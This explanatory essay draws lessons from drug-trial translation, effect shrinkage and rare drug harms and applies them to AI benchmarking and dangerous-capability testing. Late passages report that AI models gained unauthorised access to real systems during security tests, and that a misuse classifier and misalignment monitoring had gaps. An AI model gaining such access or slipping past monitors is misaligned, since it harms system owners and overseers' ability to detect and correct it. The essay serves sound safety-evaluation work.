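| Phase 3 trials | 50 | 6% | 1.00 |

The apparent benefit halved between animals and early trials, then disappeared in phase 3. Differences between rodents and people cannot explain the second drop, because both kinds of trial involved patients. A simple lack of safeguards cannot explain it either. *Analysis of early phase and subsequent phase III stroke studies of neuroprotectants* (2014) found that most early trials already used randomisation, blinded assessment and several hospitals. Phase 3 trials differed mainly in having more patients. No single feature of the early trials was significantly associated with a correct prediction of the phase 3 result.

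Some of these drugs should perhaps never have reached patients. *The 1027th target candidate in stroke* (2012) cites a review of 1,026 candidate treatments, 114 of which researchers had tested in people. For 42% of those, human testing began before anyone had reported the animal results, and researchers did not always choose the drugs that had worked best in animals. The animal tests were not at fault when developers decided to test a drug in people without using the results.

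Rodent studies have also yielded useful predictions. Alteplase, which dissolves clots, works in both mice and people. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues (2022) note in *Predictive validity in drug discovery* that it helps mice in well-run studies when given up to about three hours after a stroke, and patients up to about four and a half. Another drug, tirilazad, was typically given after ten minutes in animals but after five hours in patients. The animal results might have held in people if doctors could have treated patients as quickly.

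### How many treatments reach patients

Stroke is an unusually difficult field. *Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) gives a wider view by combining 122 reviews covering 54 diseases. Of 281 treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached some kind of human study, 40% a randomised trial and 5% approval. Among treatments that reached each stage, the median time from the first animal study was five years to a human study, seven to a randomised trial and ten to approval. The last figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 14 approvals.

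These percentages combine treatments that dropped out for different reasons. Half the treatments were never tested in people, perhaps because nobody paid for a trial, so they did not necessarily fail. Of those that were tested in people, about one in ten won approval. For 49 treatments, the first published animal study came after the first clinical trial.

The same paper reports 86% agreement between positive results in animals and people, meaning that for a typical treatment, human studies were positive 86% as often as animal studies. If eight in ten animal studies of a drug are positive and seven in ten human studies are, the ratio is 0.88. The 86% figure is compatible with 5% approval because it is not the share of treatments working in animals that also work in people.

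Ineichen and colleagues calculated the ratio only for the 62 treatments with at least five published animal studies, and researchers are more likely to keep studying a treatment that looks promising. The human studies included small pilots and reports on a few patients, and a study counted as positive if its authors described the effect on any outcome as beneficial. The share of positive results fell as the tests became stricter, from 79% of the animal studies to 62% of all the human studies and 50% of the randomised trials.

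By this method, the two SAINT trials of NXY-059 would count as one positive and one neutral result, although the drug never came close to approval. Approval normally requires convincing evidence from large trials on an outcome that matters. For diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, the ratio was 0.88 and the approval rate was 1%.

The success rate also depends on how success is defined. *Animal to human translation* (Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 121 sources and found reported rates from 0 to 100%. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the definition matters within one field. It examined 1,257 rodent and rabbit studies of treatments for sudden injuries, such as burns and spinal damage. The studies were all published between 1990 and 2010, which left at least 15 years for the treatments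 to reach patients.

About 20% of the studies led to a human trial, and people often quote this figure as the rate of successful translation. But of the 83 drugs with enough clinical data to classify, only three (3.6%) were new drugs that regulators approved for the injury tested in animals. Another 29 had approval for something else. Minocycline, an antibiotic, counts as a success if any approval is enough, but its approval is not evidence about whether results in rats with spinal injuries predict results in patients with spinal injuries. Because all 83 drugs had already reached human trials, the 3.6% is not directly comparable with the 5% that Ineichen and colleagues found among everything tested in animals.

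Researchers' enthusiasm for a drug was a poor predictor of whether it would work in patients. Of the 12 animal studies of progesterone for brain injury, half led to human trials, one of the highest shares in the review. Progesterone then failed in two phase 3 trials with a combined total of more than 2,000 patients. Methods in these fields have improved only slowly. Entwistle and colleagues cite a Danish survey in which the share of animal studies that reported random assignment rose from 24% in 2009 to 41% in 2018.

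### What a positive result is worth

A fairly accurate test can still give mostly wrong positive results if few of the candidates work. Suppose researchers test 1,000 drugs, of which 5% are effective (the base rate). The test detects 80% of the effective drugs (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects 80% of the ineffective ones (its specificity).

- Of the 50 effective drugs, 40 test positive.
- Of the 950 ineffective drugs, 190 test positive.
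- A positive result is therefore right 40 times out of 230, or about 17% of the time.

If the specificity rises to 95%, the false positives fall from 190 to about 48, and a positive result is right 46% of the time. Raising the sensitivity to 95% instead would help much less, increasing the figure from 17% to 20%. When few candidates work, most errors come from the large number that don't. In general:

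probability that a positive result is right = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

A second test with 80% sensitivity and specificity would also raise the figure from 17% to 46% if its errors were independent of the first test's. Repeating the stroke experiments did not give this full benefit. If ten laboratories all use young, healthy rats and treat them early, they may all be wrong about the same drug.

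Schmidt-Pogoda and colleagues made a similar calculation for stroke. They estimated that the average animal experiment used so few animals that it had only a 17% chance of detecting a real effect. They assumed that between a third and two-fifths of the drugs tested worked, and allowed for a 30% bias towards positive results. Suppose this means that 30% of results that would otherwise be negative come out positive. If a third of the drugs worked, 300 experiments would include 100 on effective drugs, of which about 42 would appear positive, and 200 on ineffective drugs, of which about 67 would. Only 38% of the positive results would be correct. Given the phase 3 results, even a base rate of one-third seems too high.

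For an AI demonstration, the base rate would be the share of all attempted uses, including those never published, in which AI performs well in practice. If the sensitivity is 80%, the value of a successful demonstration depends heavily on the base rate.

| Base rate | Positive result is right, 80% specificity | Positive result is right, 95% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 46% |
| 20% | 50% | 80% |
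| 50% | 80% | 94% |

Nobody has a good count of how many AI demonstrations lead to success in use. Every new drug that enters human trials has an application on file with the regulator, but failed AI demonstrations often leave no public record. Researchers would also need to agree on what counts as success and follow each demonstration long enough to check, and by then a better model may have made the task easy. The success rate is probably much higher for a modest extension of something AI already does well than for a task unlike any it has done before, so a single average for all of AI would not be very useful.

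The base rate also affects the reliability of negative results, which matter for dangerous-capability thresholds. With the 80% test above and a base rate of 5%, only about 1% of negative results are wrong. If half of all new models have the dangerous ability, 20% of negative results are wrong. A negative result therefore becomes less reassuring as models improve, even if the test's accuracy does not change.

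### Better tests or more candidates

Drug researchers can look for more candidates or build better tests. To compare the two, Scannell and colleagues defined predictive validity as the correlation, across many candidates, between a test's scores and how useful the drugs prove in people. This is close to the trial-level surrogacy described in the previous section. A correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an R-squared of 0.25.

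In their main example, one candidate in 1,000 is good enough to work in patients, and researchers test 10,000 and choose the one with the highest score. If the correlation between test scores and performance in patients is 0.4, the chosen drug has a 5% chance of working. If it is 0.5, the chance is 10%. To reach 10% with the weaker test, researchers would have to screen about 40 times as many candidates.

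The reason is easiest to see if both the scores and the drugs' true usefulness follow a normal distribution. If r is the correlation and z is a candidate's score, in standard deviations above average, then:

- the candidate's expected usefulness is r × z standard deviations above average
- its actual usefulness varies around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − r²)

A drug in the top 0.1% is at least 3.1 standard deviations above average in usefulness. The best test score among 10,000 candidates is typically about 3.9 standard deviations above average. If test scores correlate with usefulness at 0.4, we would expect that candidate's usefulness to be only 1.5 standard deviations above average, so it needs a lot of luck to reach the top 0.1%. Screening ten times as many candidates raises the best score to about 4.4 and the expected usefulness to just under 1.8, with about a 7% chance of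 success. Improving the test's correlation to 0.5 instead raises the expected usefulness to 1.9, with less variation around that estimate and about a 9% chance of success. As the search grows, the best scores increasingly reflect luck in the test, which is also a problem for an AI team that tries thousands of prompts and keeps the top scorer.

Antibiotics may be a real example. In the early 1930s Gerhard Domagk tested a few hundred dyes, partly in infected mice, and found Prontosil, which led to the first widely useful antibacterial drugs. From the mid-1990s GlaxoSmithKline ran 67 automated searches, each testing whether any of up to 500,000 compounds acted on isolated bacterial proteins. The company found no broad-spectrum drug worth testing in patients. Many compounds that act on an isolated protein cannot get into a living bacterium or stay there, whereas a dye that cured a mouse had already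 done both. Scannell and colleagues acknowledge that the later searches also had a harder goal, because Prontosil acted on a narrower range of bacteria.

Companies rarely measure predictive validity. They test drugs in people only if the drugs did well in earlier tests, so they never learn how many of the rejected drugs would have worked. Results for the other drugs take years, and many projects end for reasons unrelated to the earlier tests. Scannell and colleagues suggest checking whether a new test can distinguish drugs with known good effects from those with known bad effects. They also recommend stating the conditions in which a test is likely to be predictive. For example, fast-growing cancer cells in a dish helped researchers find good drugs for childhood leukaemia, which also grows quickly, but few for slower-growing cancers.

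### Drugs designed with AI

Companies now use AI to design drugs. Santoro (2026) describes an analysis by the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which looked at roughly two dozen molecules that companies had found with AI and begun testing in people. The table compares the analysis's results with the historical rates it used and the FDA percentages given earlier.

| Phase | FDA's public guide | Historical rate in the BCG analysis | AI-discovered molecules |
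|---|---|---|---|
| 1, mainly safety | 70% | About 50% | 80 to 90% |
| 2, first tests of efficacy | 33% | About 40% | About 40% |
| 3, confirmation of efficacy | 25 to 30% | Not given | No record yet |

AI-discovered molecules did better in phase 1, but not clearly better in phase 2. Their phase 1 success rate was 30 to 40 percentage points above the consultants' historical rate and 10 to 20 above the FDA's. The phase 2 result is very imprecise, because even if all two dozen molecules had finished that phase, a success rate of 40% would have a confidence interval of roughly 20% to 60%.

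In an opinion piece, Santoro argues that AI is better at designing molecules than at choosing what they should do. Chemistry largely determines whether a molecule is stable, binds to a protein and is tolerable to the body, and there is plenty of data on it. But the effect of blocking that protein on the course of a disease depends on biology that researchers often do not understand. Trials mostly test the molecule itself in phase 1 and begin to test whether it changes the disease in phase 2.

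The consultants estimated that AI roughly doubles a drug's chance of getting from phase 1 to approval, from 5–10% to 9–18%. Almost all of this gain comes from phase 1, and they assumed AI-discovered drugs would do as well as others in phase 3. The 5–10% baseline is also uncertain, since Entwistle and colleagues put the usual chance of approval at 10–14%.

Results for individual drugs have been mixed. Recursion, one of the best-known companies in the field, abandoned its leading AI-discovered drug in 2025 when early signs of benefit did not last. The same year, Insilico Medicine published positive phase 2 results for rentosertib, which treats the lung-scarring disease idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis.

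A phase 3 trial of rentosertib began in September 2026. When Santoro wrote, no regulator had yet approved a drug discovered with AI.

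## Famous medical findings and why effects shrink when repeated

Stroke drugs seemed to help patients in early trials and then did nothing in phase 3. To see how often this happens to medicine's most influential findings, Ioannidis (2005), in *Contradicted and Initially Stronger Effects in Highly Cited Clinical Research*, collected studies cited more than 1,000 times. The studies were published between 1990 and 2003 in one of three leading general medical journals or a prominent specialist journal, and reported new data on whether a treatment or preventive measure worked. Of the 49 that qualified, 45 reported a benefit. Ioannidis compared these with other research on the same question that had a better design or, for randomised trials, at least 30% as many participants.

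| What other research found | Studies |
|---|---|
| No benefit | 7 (16%) |
| A benefit half as large or less, or one that was shorter-lived or limited to some settings | 7 (16%) |
| A similar benefit | 20 (44%) |
| No comparable research | 11 (24%) |

Later research contradicted or weakened 14 (41%) of the 34 findings it retested. This included findings from five of the six studies without random assignment, compared with nine of the 39 randomised trials. The randomised trials whose findings were contradicted or weakened had a median of 624 participants, compared with 2,165 for the rest. Being highly cited made no clear difference. In a matched group of 49 less-cited articles, later research contradicted or weakened 10 of the 38 positive findings.

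One of the contradicted trials tested an antibody against sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Among 200 patients, the antibody seemed to cut deaths by almost half. A later trial with 2,199 patients found 11% more deaths with the antibody, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### Very large effects and repeated experiments

Pereira, Horwitz and Ioannidis (2012), in *Empirical Evaluation of Very Large Treatment Effects of Medical Interventions*, examined 85,002 treatment comparisons in the Cochrane Database, a collection of systematic reviews. About 16% included a statistically significant trial with a very large effect, defined as an odds ratio of at least 5. These trials were usually small, and in the typical one, fewer than 20 patients had the outcome being measured.

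Pooling the striking trial with the other trials on its topic reduced the median odds ratio from 11.88 to 4.20 when the striking trial came first, and from 10.02 to 2.60 when it came later. Choosing the most extreme of several trials selects more strongly for luck than choosing the first, which may explain the larger proportional fall in the second group. The pooled figures still include the striking trial, so they understate how much weaker the other results were. Of 500 topics the three researchers sampled, 46 kept a very large and well-supported effect, and none of those effects was on deaths.

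Laboratory findings have shrunk even more. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology tried to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers, but completed only 50. One obstacle was that the data needed to calculate effect sizes were public for only four of the 193 (Errington, Denis et al., 2021, *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology*). *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur et al., 2021) reports that the median effect fell 85%, from 2.96 standard deviations to 0.43, and that 108 of the 118 comparable effects were smaller when repeated. Still, 79% of the positive findings were in the same direction as the originals, and the larger original effects tended to remain larger (a rank correlation of 0.47). The original experiments were therefore more useful for ranking the effects than for estimating their size.

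### The winner's curse

Selection alone can produce drops like these. The winner's curse is the overestimate that arises when people pick out results because they were large. Suppose a treatment has a true effect of 0.2, each study measures it with a standard error of 0.2, and researchers report only results more than 1.96 standard errors above zero.

1. A study must find an effect above 1.96 × 0.2 = 0.392 to be reported.
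2. Since the true effect is 0.2, chance must add at least 0.192, or 0.96 standard errors. This happens in about 17% of studies.
3. In those studies, chance adds 1.49 standard errors on average, or about 0.3.
4. The average reported effect is therefore 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5, two and a half times the truth.

The third step uses the formula for the average of the upper tail of a normal distribution:

average reported effect = true effect + standard error × φ(k) ÷ [1 − Φ(k)]

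Here k is the number of standard errors that chance must add (0.96), φ(k) is the height of the normal curve at that point, and 1 − Φ(k) is the area beyond it. Cutting the standard error to 0.05 would take 16 times as many participants, but nearly every study would then pass the cut-off, and the average report would be only about 1% too high. Van Zwet and Cator (2020) proved in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* that the exaggeration always grows as a study's power (its chance of detecting the true effect) falls.

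Most trials have little power. *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials* (van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues, 2023) analysed the main results of 23,551 trials and estimated the median power at 13%. Designers usually aim for 80% or 90%, but they base the calculation on the effect they hope for. The table shows the consequences for different P values. A P value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the treatment had no effect.

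| P value of the first trial | Median overestimate | Chance that an identical trial is significant in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 56% | 37% |
| 0.005 to 0.01 | 41% | 48% |
| 0.001 to 0.005 | 35% | 58% |
| Below 0.001 | 16% | 86% |

These figures cover chance alone, because the method assumes the trials had no other bias. They also show that a failed repeat does not prove the first finding false. With a first P value of 0.03, a repeat is more likely to fail than succeed, even though the direction of the effect is right about 95% of the time.

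### Correcting for luck

Statisticians can correct a striking result by shrinking it towards what is normal for the field:

expected true effect = w × reported effect

w = between-study variance ÷ (between-study variance + sampling variance)

The weight w is the reliability introduced earlier for evals and A/B tests, applied here to studies. The between-study variance is the variance of the studies' true effects, and the sampling variance is the square of the standard error. If true effects vary widely and the study is precise, w is close to 1 and the reported effect barely shrinks. In the example above, a between-study standard deviation of 0.2 gives w = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 0.04) = 0.5, so a reported effect of 0.5 shrinks to 0.25. This formula assumes that effects in the field average zero. If they average m, the estimate becomes m + w × (reported effect − m).

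For the sepsis antibody, suppose that 50 of 100 patients died without it and 30 of 100 with it. The logarithm of the ratio of the two death rates is −0.51, with a sampling variance of 0.033. If true effects in the field have a standard deviation of 0.2 on this scale, w is 0.55 and the expected reduction in deaths falls from 40% to 24%. If the standard deviation is 0.1, which suits a field where few drugs have changed death rates much, w is 0.23 and the expected reduction is 11%. Either would have been a better forecast than 40%, though judging by the larger trial, both were probably still too high.

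Shrinking an early estimate corrects only for luck. A study of 48,470 nurses found 44% less heart disease among those taking hormone replacement therapy, but a later randomised trial found that the therapy raised the risk of heart problems by 29%. Studying more nurses would not have solved this if those who chose hormones were also healthier in other ways. An early trial of zidovudine, an HIV drug, found that it slowed the disease by 60% in the first year. Ioannidis judged this result accurate, but the benefit had gone after 18 months.

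Sometimes an effect shrinks because of both luck and a difference in setting. In a trial of 395 heart attack patients, reopening the artery with a balloon led to 58% fewer deaths and repeat attacks than a clot-dissolving drug. When trials were pooled, the reduction was 30%, and the benefit was mostly confined to specialist centres. Repeating a study under its original conditions helps to separate the two causes, because any shrinkage there should come from luck rather than a change in setting.

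### How AI results are selected

AI developers can run a test many times and report the best score. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score will vary between runs with a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points. The best score from 20 runs will average about 69%, but the next run will probably score close to 60%. A single hand-picked example is even less informative, because an agent that succeeds 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

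Developers can also choose the benchmark after seeing the results. If two equally good models are tested on ten benchmarks, and each comparison has a standard error of three points, either developer can expect a lead of about 4.6 points on its most favourable benchmark. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem with Humanity's Last Exam, whose organisers kept only questions that five chosen models had failed. This makes those five models look worse than they are and any newer model look better by comparison.

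Scoring rules also leave room for choice. On *Accelerate Bench* (2026), a set of 32 tasks that involve speeding up scientific software, Claude Opus 5.5 scores 59.4% if three tasks count as failures, 65.6% if they are left out, and 65.2% if another Claude model's attempts at them are used instead. Marie (2026), in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, complains that developers give very little detail about such choices when they publish scores for coding agents.

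A model may also have seen the test items in training. In one experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a small model trained on the questions from six benchmarks averaged 53.3%, while a copy trained on clean data averaged 42.5%. Repeating the test would not reveal this contamination, because the model would reproduce the memorized answers, and the shrinkage formula would not correct for it. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) points out that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith, partly because researchers gradually settle on methods that suit a popular benchmark.

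### Retesting on fresh items

The best check is to test the model on items it cannot have seen. In 2024, researchers were already writing replicas of existing benchmarks for this purpose. More recently, Lo and Lo created MaxxBench by changing the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a coding benchmark. Some changes were as small as requiring lowercase filenames. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated the comparison with two models. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% on DeepSWE to 62.5% on MaxxBench, and Kimi K3.1 Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

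Both models kept about four-fifths of their original scores, and Kimi stayed ahead. The falls are probably too large to be chance, but familiarity may not fully explain them, since changing a task can also make it harder. The same problem affects comparisons between an old benchmark and a new one. In May 2026, VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on an older coding benchmark and zero on the then-new DeepSWE. DeepSWE's tasks were also harder, so memory cannot explain the whole difference.

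*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also looked for direct evidence of memorised questions in four base models, which are language models not yet trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced the test's next questions and their answers in order, including a typing error in the original. The researchers then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong.

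| Base model | Original average | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE dropped from first place to last. The drop probably overstates the effect of the detected leaks, because a model might have solved some of the leaked questions without having seen them. However, the method misses any question that a model has memorised but does not write out. The size of the drop also varies too much between models for one standard discount to work for all of them.

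### When a result should hold up or improve

We should expect little shrinkage when developers fix the tasks in advance, run many of them and report every attempt. Suppose models' true scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 10 points. For a model that solves about 60% of tasks, a single run of 100 tasks gives w = 0.81, so a score 20 points above average should shrink to about 16 points above. With 1,000 tasks, w is 0.98 and the score should barely shrink. Running the same 100 tasks ten times helps less, because it averages out the luck in each run but not the luck in which tasks the developers chose.

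Outsiders can judge this only if they can see what was left out. *Accelerate Bench* publishes every run, including failed and replaced ones. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, wants every leaderboard to have an audit trail with checks for leaks and a second score on any cleaner subset of the tasks.

Later scores can also be higher, sometimes because the first test was faulty. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that work through a command line, repaired some of its tasks. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) reports that the average pass rate then rose from 5% to 80% on one programming task and fell from 53% to 37% on another, whose old version had accepted wrong answers. Stricter marking can lower scores across a whole benchmark. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthened the tests for half the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, and the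 top five agents lost an average of 14.6 points.

Better elicitation can raise a score too. When a team tries 50 prompts and keeps the best, its score rises partly through luck and partly through real improvement. The team can separate the two by running the winning prompt on new tasks. Any gain that remains comes from better elicitation, and users could get it as well.

For dangerous capabilities, the best of many attempts may even be the right thing to measure. A hacker who can retry easily and recognise success does not need a reliable agent. Twenty attempts with the 5% agent described above would give the hacker a 64% chance of getting in, if the attempts are independent and nobody notices the failures.

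## Unexpected drug harms and what a negative safety test can show

An agent that succeeds at 5% of its attempts has a 60% chance of failing all ten runs of a test, so its developer may conclude that it cannot do the task. Drug researchers have the same problem when they look for harms. If they find none, the drug may be safe, or it may cause a harm that is too rare for the test to catch, takes longer to appear, or never occurs in the animals they used.

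### An antibody that was safe in monkeys

TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat leukaemia and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. The antibody attached to CD28, a receptor on the immune system's T cells. These cells normally also need another signal before they multiply, but TGN1412 could activate them through CD28 alone. Animal studies suggested that this would mainly increase the number of regulatory T cells, which restrain the rest of the immune system.

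Attarwala (2010) explains in *TGN1412* that the antibody bound poorly to the rodent version of CD28, so TeGenero relied on safety tests in monkeys, whose version it believed to be identical to the human one. The monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. The company chose a dose 500 times smaller, 0.1 mg per kilogram, for the first human volunteers.

Six healthy men received this dose in London on 13 March 2006. Their T cells soon released large amounts of cytokines, the chemical signals that drive inflammation, and their organs began to fail. *Cancer immunotherapy trials* reports that all six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours and that all survived, some with permanent injuries.

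Scientists took six years to work out why the monkeys had not reacted. *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa* attributes the human reaction to effector memory T cells, which respond quickly to infections the body has met before. These cells carry CD28 in people but not in the monkeys, so testing more monkeys or giving them a higher dose would not have revealed the danger. *Living in LALA land* adds that researchers probably also underestimated the role of the antibody's other end, the Fc region, in activating the cells.

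There had been some warnings. Cytokine levels had risen moderately in the animal tests, a few patients had reacted badly to other antibodies, and TeGenero's brochure mentioned that the drug might cause cytokine release. Staff gave the sixth volunteer his infusion after the first had begun to feel ill. If they had waited a day after treating the first man, they would probably have harmed only him.

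### Harms that appear late or need a virus

Attarwala also describes fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B. Researchers gave animals of several species 100 times the human dose and saw no sign of the injury that later killed patients. A pilot study of 43 patients, who took the drug for two or four weeks, found no liver damage either. In the 13th week of a phase 2 trial, one patient suddenly developed liver damage and a build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers stopped the drug for everyone, but seven more patients developed severe liver damage. Five of them died, and the other two survived only after transplants.

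Researchers later gave fialuridine to woodchucks infected with hepatitis B and saw similar damage from about the 12th week. Longer animal tests could have revealed this harm, but nobody had run them before the human trial.

Natalizumab, a drug for multiple sclerosis, keeps immune cells out of the brain. As Ineichen and colleagues note, it worked in animals and people, but the animal studies missed a severe side effect caused by the JC virus, which rodents do not carry. Many people carry the virus without symptoms, but when natalizumab keeps immune cells away, it can multiply in the brain and cause an infection that often kills or disables the patient. The drug went on sale in the United States in November 2004, and its makers suspended sales three months later after the first cases. An early estimate put the risk at about one in 1,000 patients over 18 months of treatment.

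### How often animals and people agree

Leenaars and colleagues recalculated the results of Litchfield's older comparison of drug effects in rats, dogs and people. Overall, the animal results correctly predicted whether an effect would occur in people 74% of the time.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Effects in people that also occurred in animals (sensitivity) | 76% |
| Effects absent in people that were also absent in animals (specificity) | 72% |
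| Effects in animals that also occurred in people | 68% |
| Effects absent in animals that were also absent in people | 79% |

In these data, a clean animal result was right slightly more often than a positive one. For any one effect, the two kinds of result were about equally informative. A positive result multiplied the odds of the effect in people by 2.7 (0.76 ÷ 0.28), and a clean result divided them by 3 (0.72 ÷ 0.24).

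Clean animal results are much weaker evidence that a drug is safe than that it lacks one particular effect, because the drug is safe only if all of them are right. If animals show none of ten possible effects, and each clean result has an independent 79% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only 9%. This calculation exaggerates the danger of a typical drug, because the figures in the table imply that 44% of the effects occurred in people, and serious harms are much rarer than that. But one correct positive result is enough to show that a drug is harmful, and doctors can also learn from it which organ to monitor.

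### What zero events can rule out

Suppose that every patient has the same probability p of being harmed. The chance that n patients all escape harm is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. For the 43 patients in the fialuridine pilot, the upper bound was about 7%, and it applied only to harms that appear within a few weeks. Researchers would have needed to treat about 3,000 patients for 18 months to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of the brain infection linked to natalizumab.

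After ten failed runs by an AI agent, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 26%. The true rate is probably well below this, but even a low rate can be dangerous if a user can keep trying. An agent with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

| Test runs, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Chance of a success in 100 attempts at that rate |
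|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | Almost 100% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 26% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10% |

Testers therefore need far more runs than an attacker is likely to make. To keep the upper bound on the attacker's chance of success below 10%, they need about 28 failed runs for each attempt the attacker could make. This is practical for a task that takes a minute, but not for one that takes a week. For long tasks, testers can learn more by recording how far the agent gets, because ten failures at the last step are much less reassuring than ten at the start.

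The formula also holds only if the test conditions match the attacker's. If the testers leave out a tool that the agent needs, the agent may fail 3,000 times and then succeed as soon as someone supplies it. More runs without the tool would not reveal this risk, just as testing more monkeys would not have revealed the danger of TeGenero's drug to humans.

A search for past incidents has similar limits. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of its models' security tests and found three cases of unauthorised access to real systems. The scan had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four cases and no others as serious. Finding all four known cases is a useful but limited check on the search method, because a method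 that detects only 47% of incidents would have about a 5% chance of finding all four.

### Dose margins and monitoring

Drug developers allow for undetected harms by starting human trials well below the highest dose that animals tolerated. The usual method adjusts that dose for body size and then divides it by at least ten. This margin allows for differences of degree, such as a volunteer who clears the drug more slowly than a monkey does. It gives much less protection against a reaction that the animals cannot have. TGN1412's margin was far larger than the usual method required, but it did not protect the volunteers.

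For a drug with a new and potentially dangerous mechanism, developers can instead start from the smallest dose they expect to have any biological effect, estimated partly from tests on human cells. Attarwala's lessons from the trial also include leaving time between dosing one volunteer and the next, and preparing to treat the reactions that theory predicts.

Monitoring after approval can find harms that are too rare or too slow for a trial to detect. Natalizumab returned to the American market in 2006 under a programme that tracked every patient, and doctors now test patients' blood for past exposure to the JC virus to judge their risk. But someone usually has to suffer the harm before doctors learn of it. This may be acceptable when the harm affects one patient at a time and doctors can stop the drug. It is a much worse way to learn that an AI model can help someone cause a mass-casualty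 attack, and a developer cannot recall a model once outsiders have copies of it.

Monitoring systems can fail too. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a security blog, reports that Anthropic had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its chemical and biological weapons classifier, a program that screens how people use its models.

### How AI developers set their thresholds

Developers can rarely test directly whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold, so they set a lower threshold on a test they can run. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls these lower thresholds "indicative thresholds". If a model scores below them, the company can treat the result as evidence that the model is below the High or Critical level. If it scores above them, the company refers the decision to its internal advisers. Google DeepMind uses "early warning evaluations", with alert thresholds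 that a model should reach before it reaches a critical capability level.

The gap between the alert score and the dangerous score works like a dose margin. It has to cover any gains from better elicitation or further training before the next test. Suppose experts think a model becomes dangerous at a score of 80%, and better tools and prompts could add 25 points before the next test. The alert should then be set at 55% or lower. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, defined its margin by effective compute, the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. The company planned to test its models after every fourfold increase and to leave room for a sixfold one.

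A safety margin is easier to set for a drug dose than for an AI capability, because milligrams measure the same thing in every test. Nobody knows how many benchmark points separate a harmless model from a dangerous one, and giving a model a new tool can raise its score without any increase in computing power.

These early-warning tests also stop working when models pass too many of them. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks before the model's release. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not establish an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but this judgement relied partly on past trends and information from Anthropic.

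Anthropic now publishes a broader argument about risk, in which test scores are only part of the evidence. The consequences of crossing a threshold are also less definite than before. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a critic's complaint that the third version of the company's policy dropped its unilateral commitment to slow or stop if it cannot provide enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility.

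### METR's review of a negative finding

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, or the pursuit of aims their developer did not intend. The company had previously rated this risk as very low. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that unknown misalignment that is both severe and pervasive is very unlikely, and that existing safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. Anthropic supports the claim about unknown misalignment with its experience of earlier models and of deliberately harmful training, its knowledge of how it trained these models, and tests of their behaviour.

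Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of alignment training or safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

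The three reviewers relied on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing. The review is therefore an informed outside judgement rather than an independent set of measurements.

It is reasonable to accept a conclusion while rejecting much of the evidence for it if other grounds support it, but those grounds may not last. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) also relied partly on the models' limited abilities, and this reason for reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

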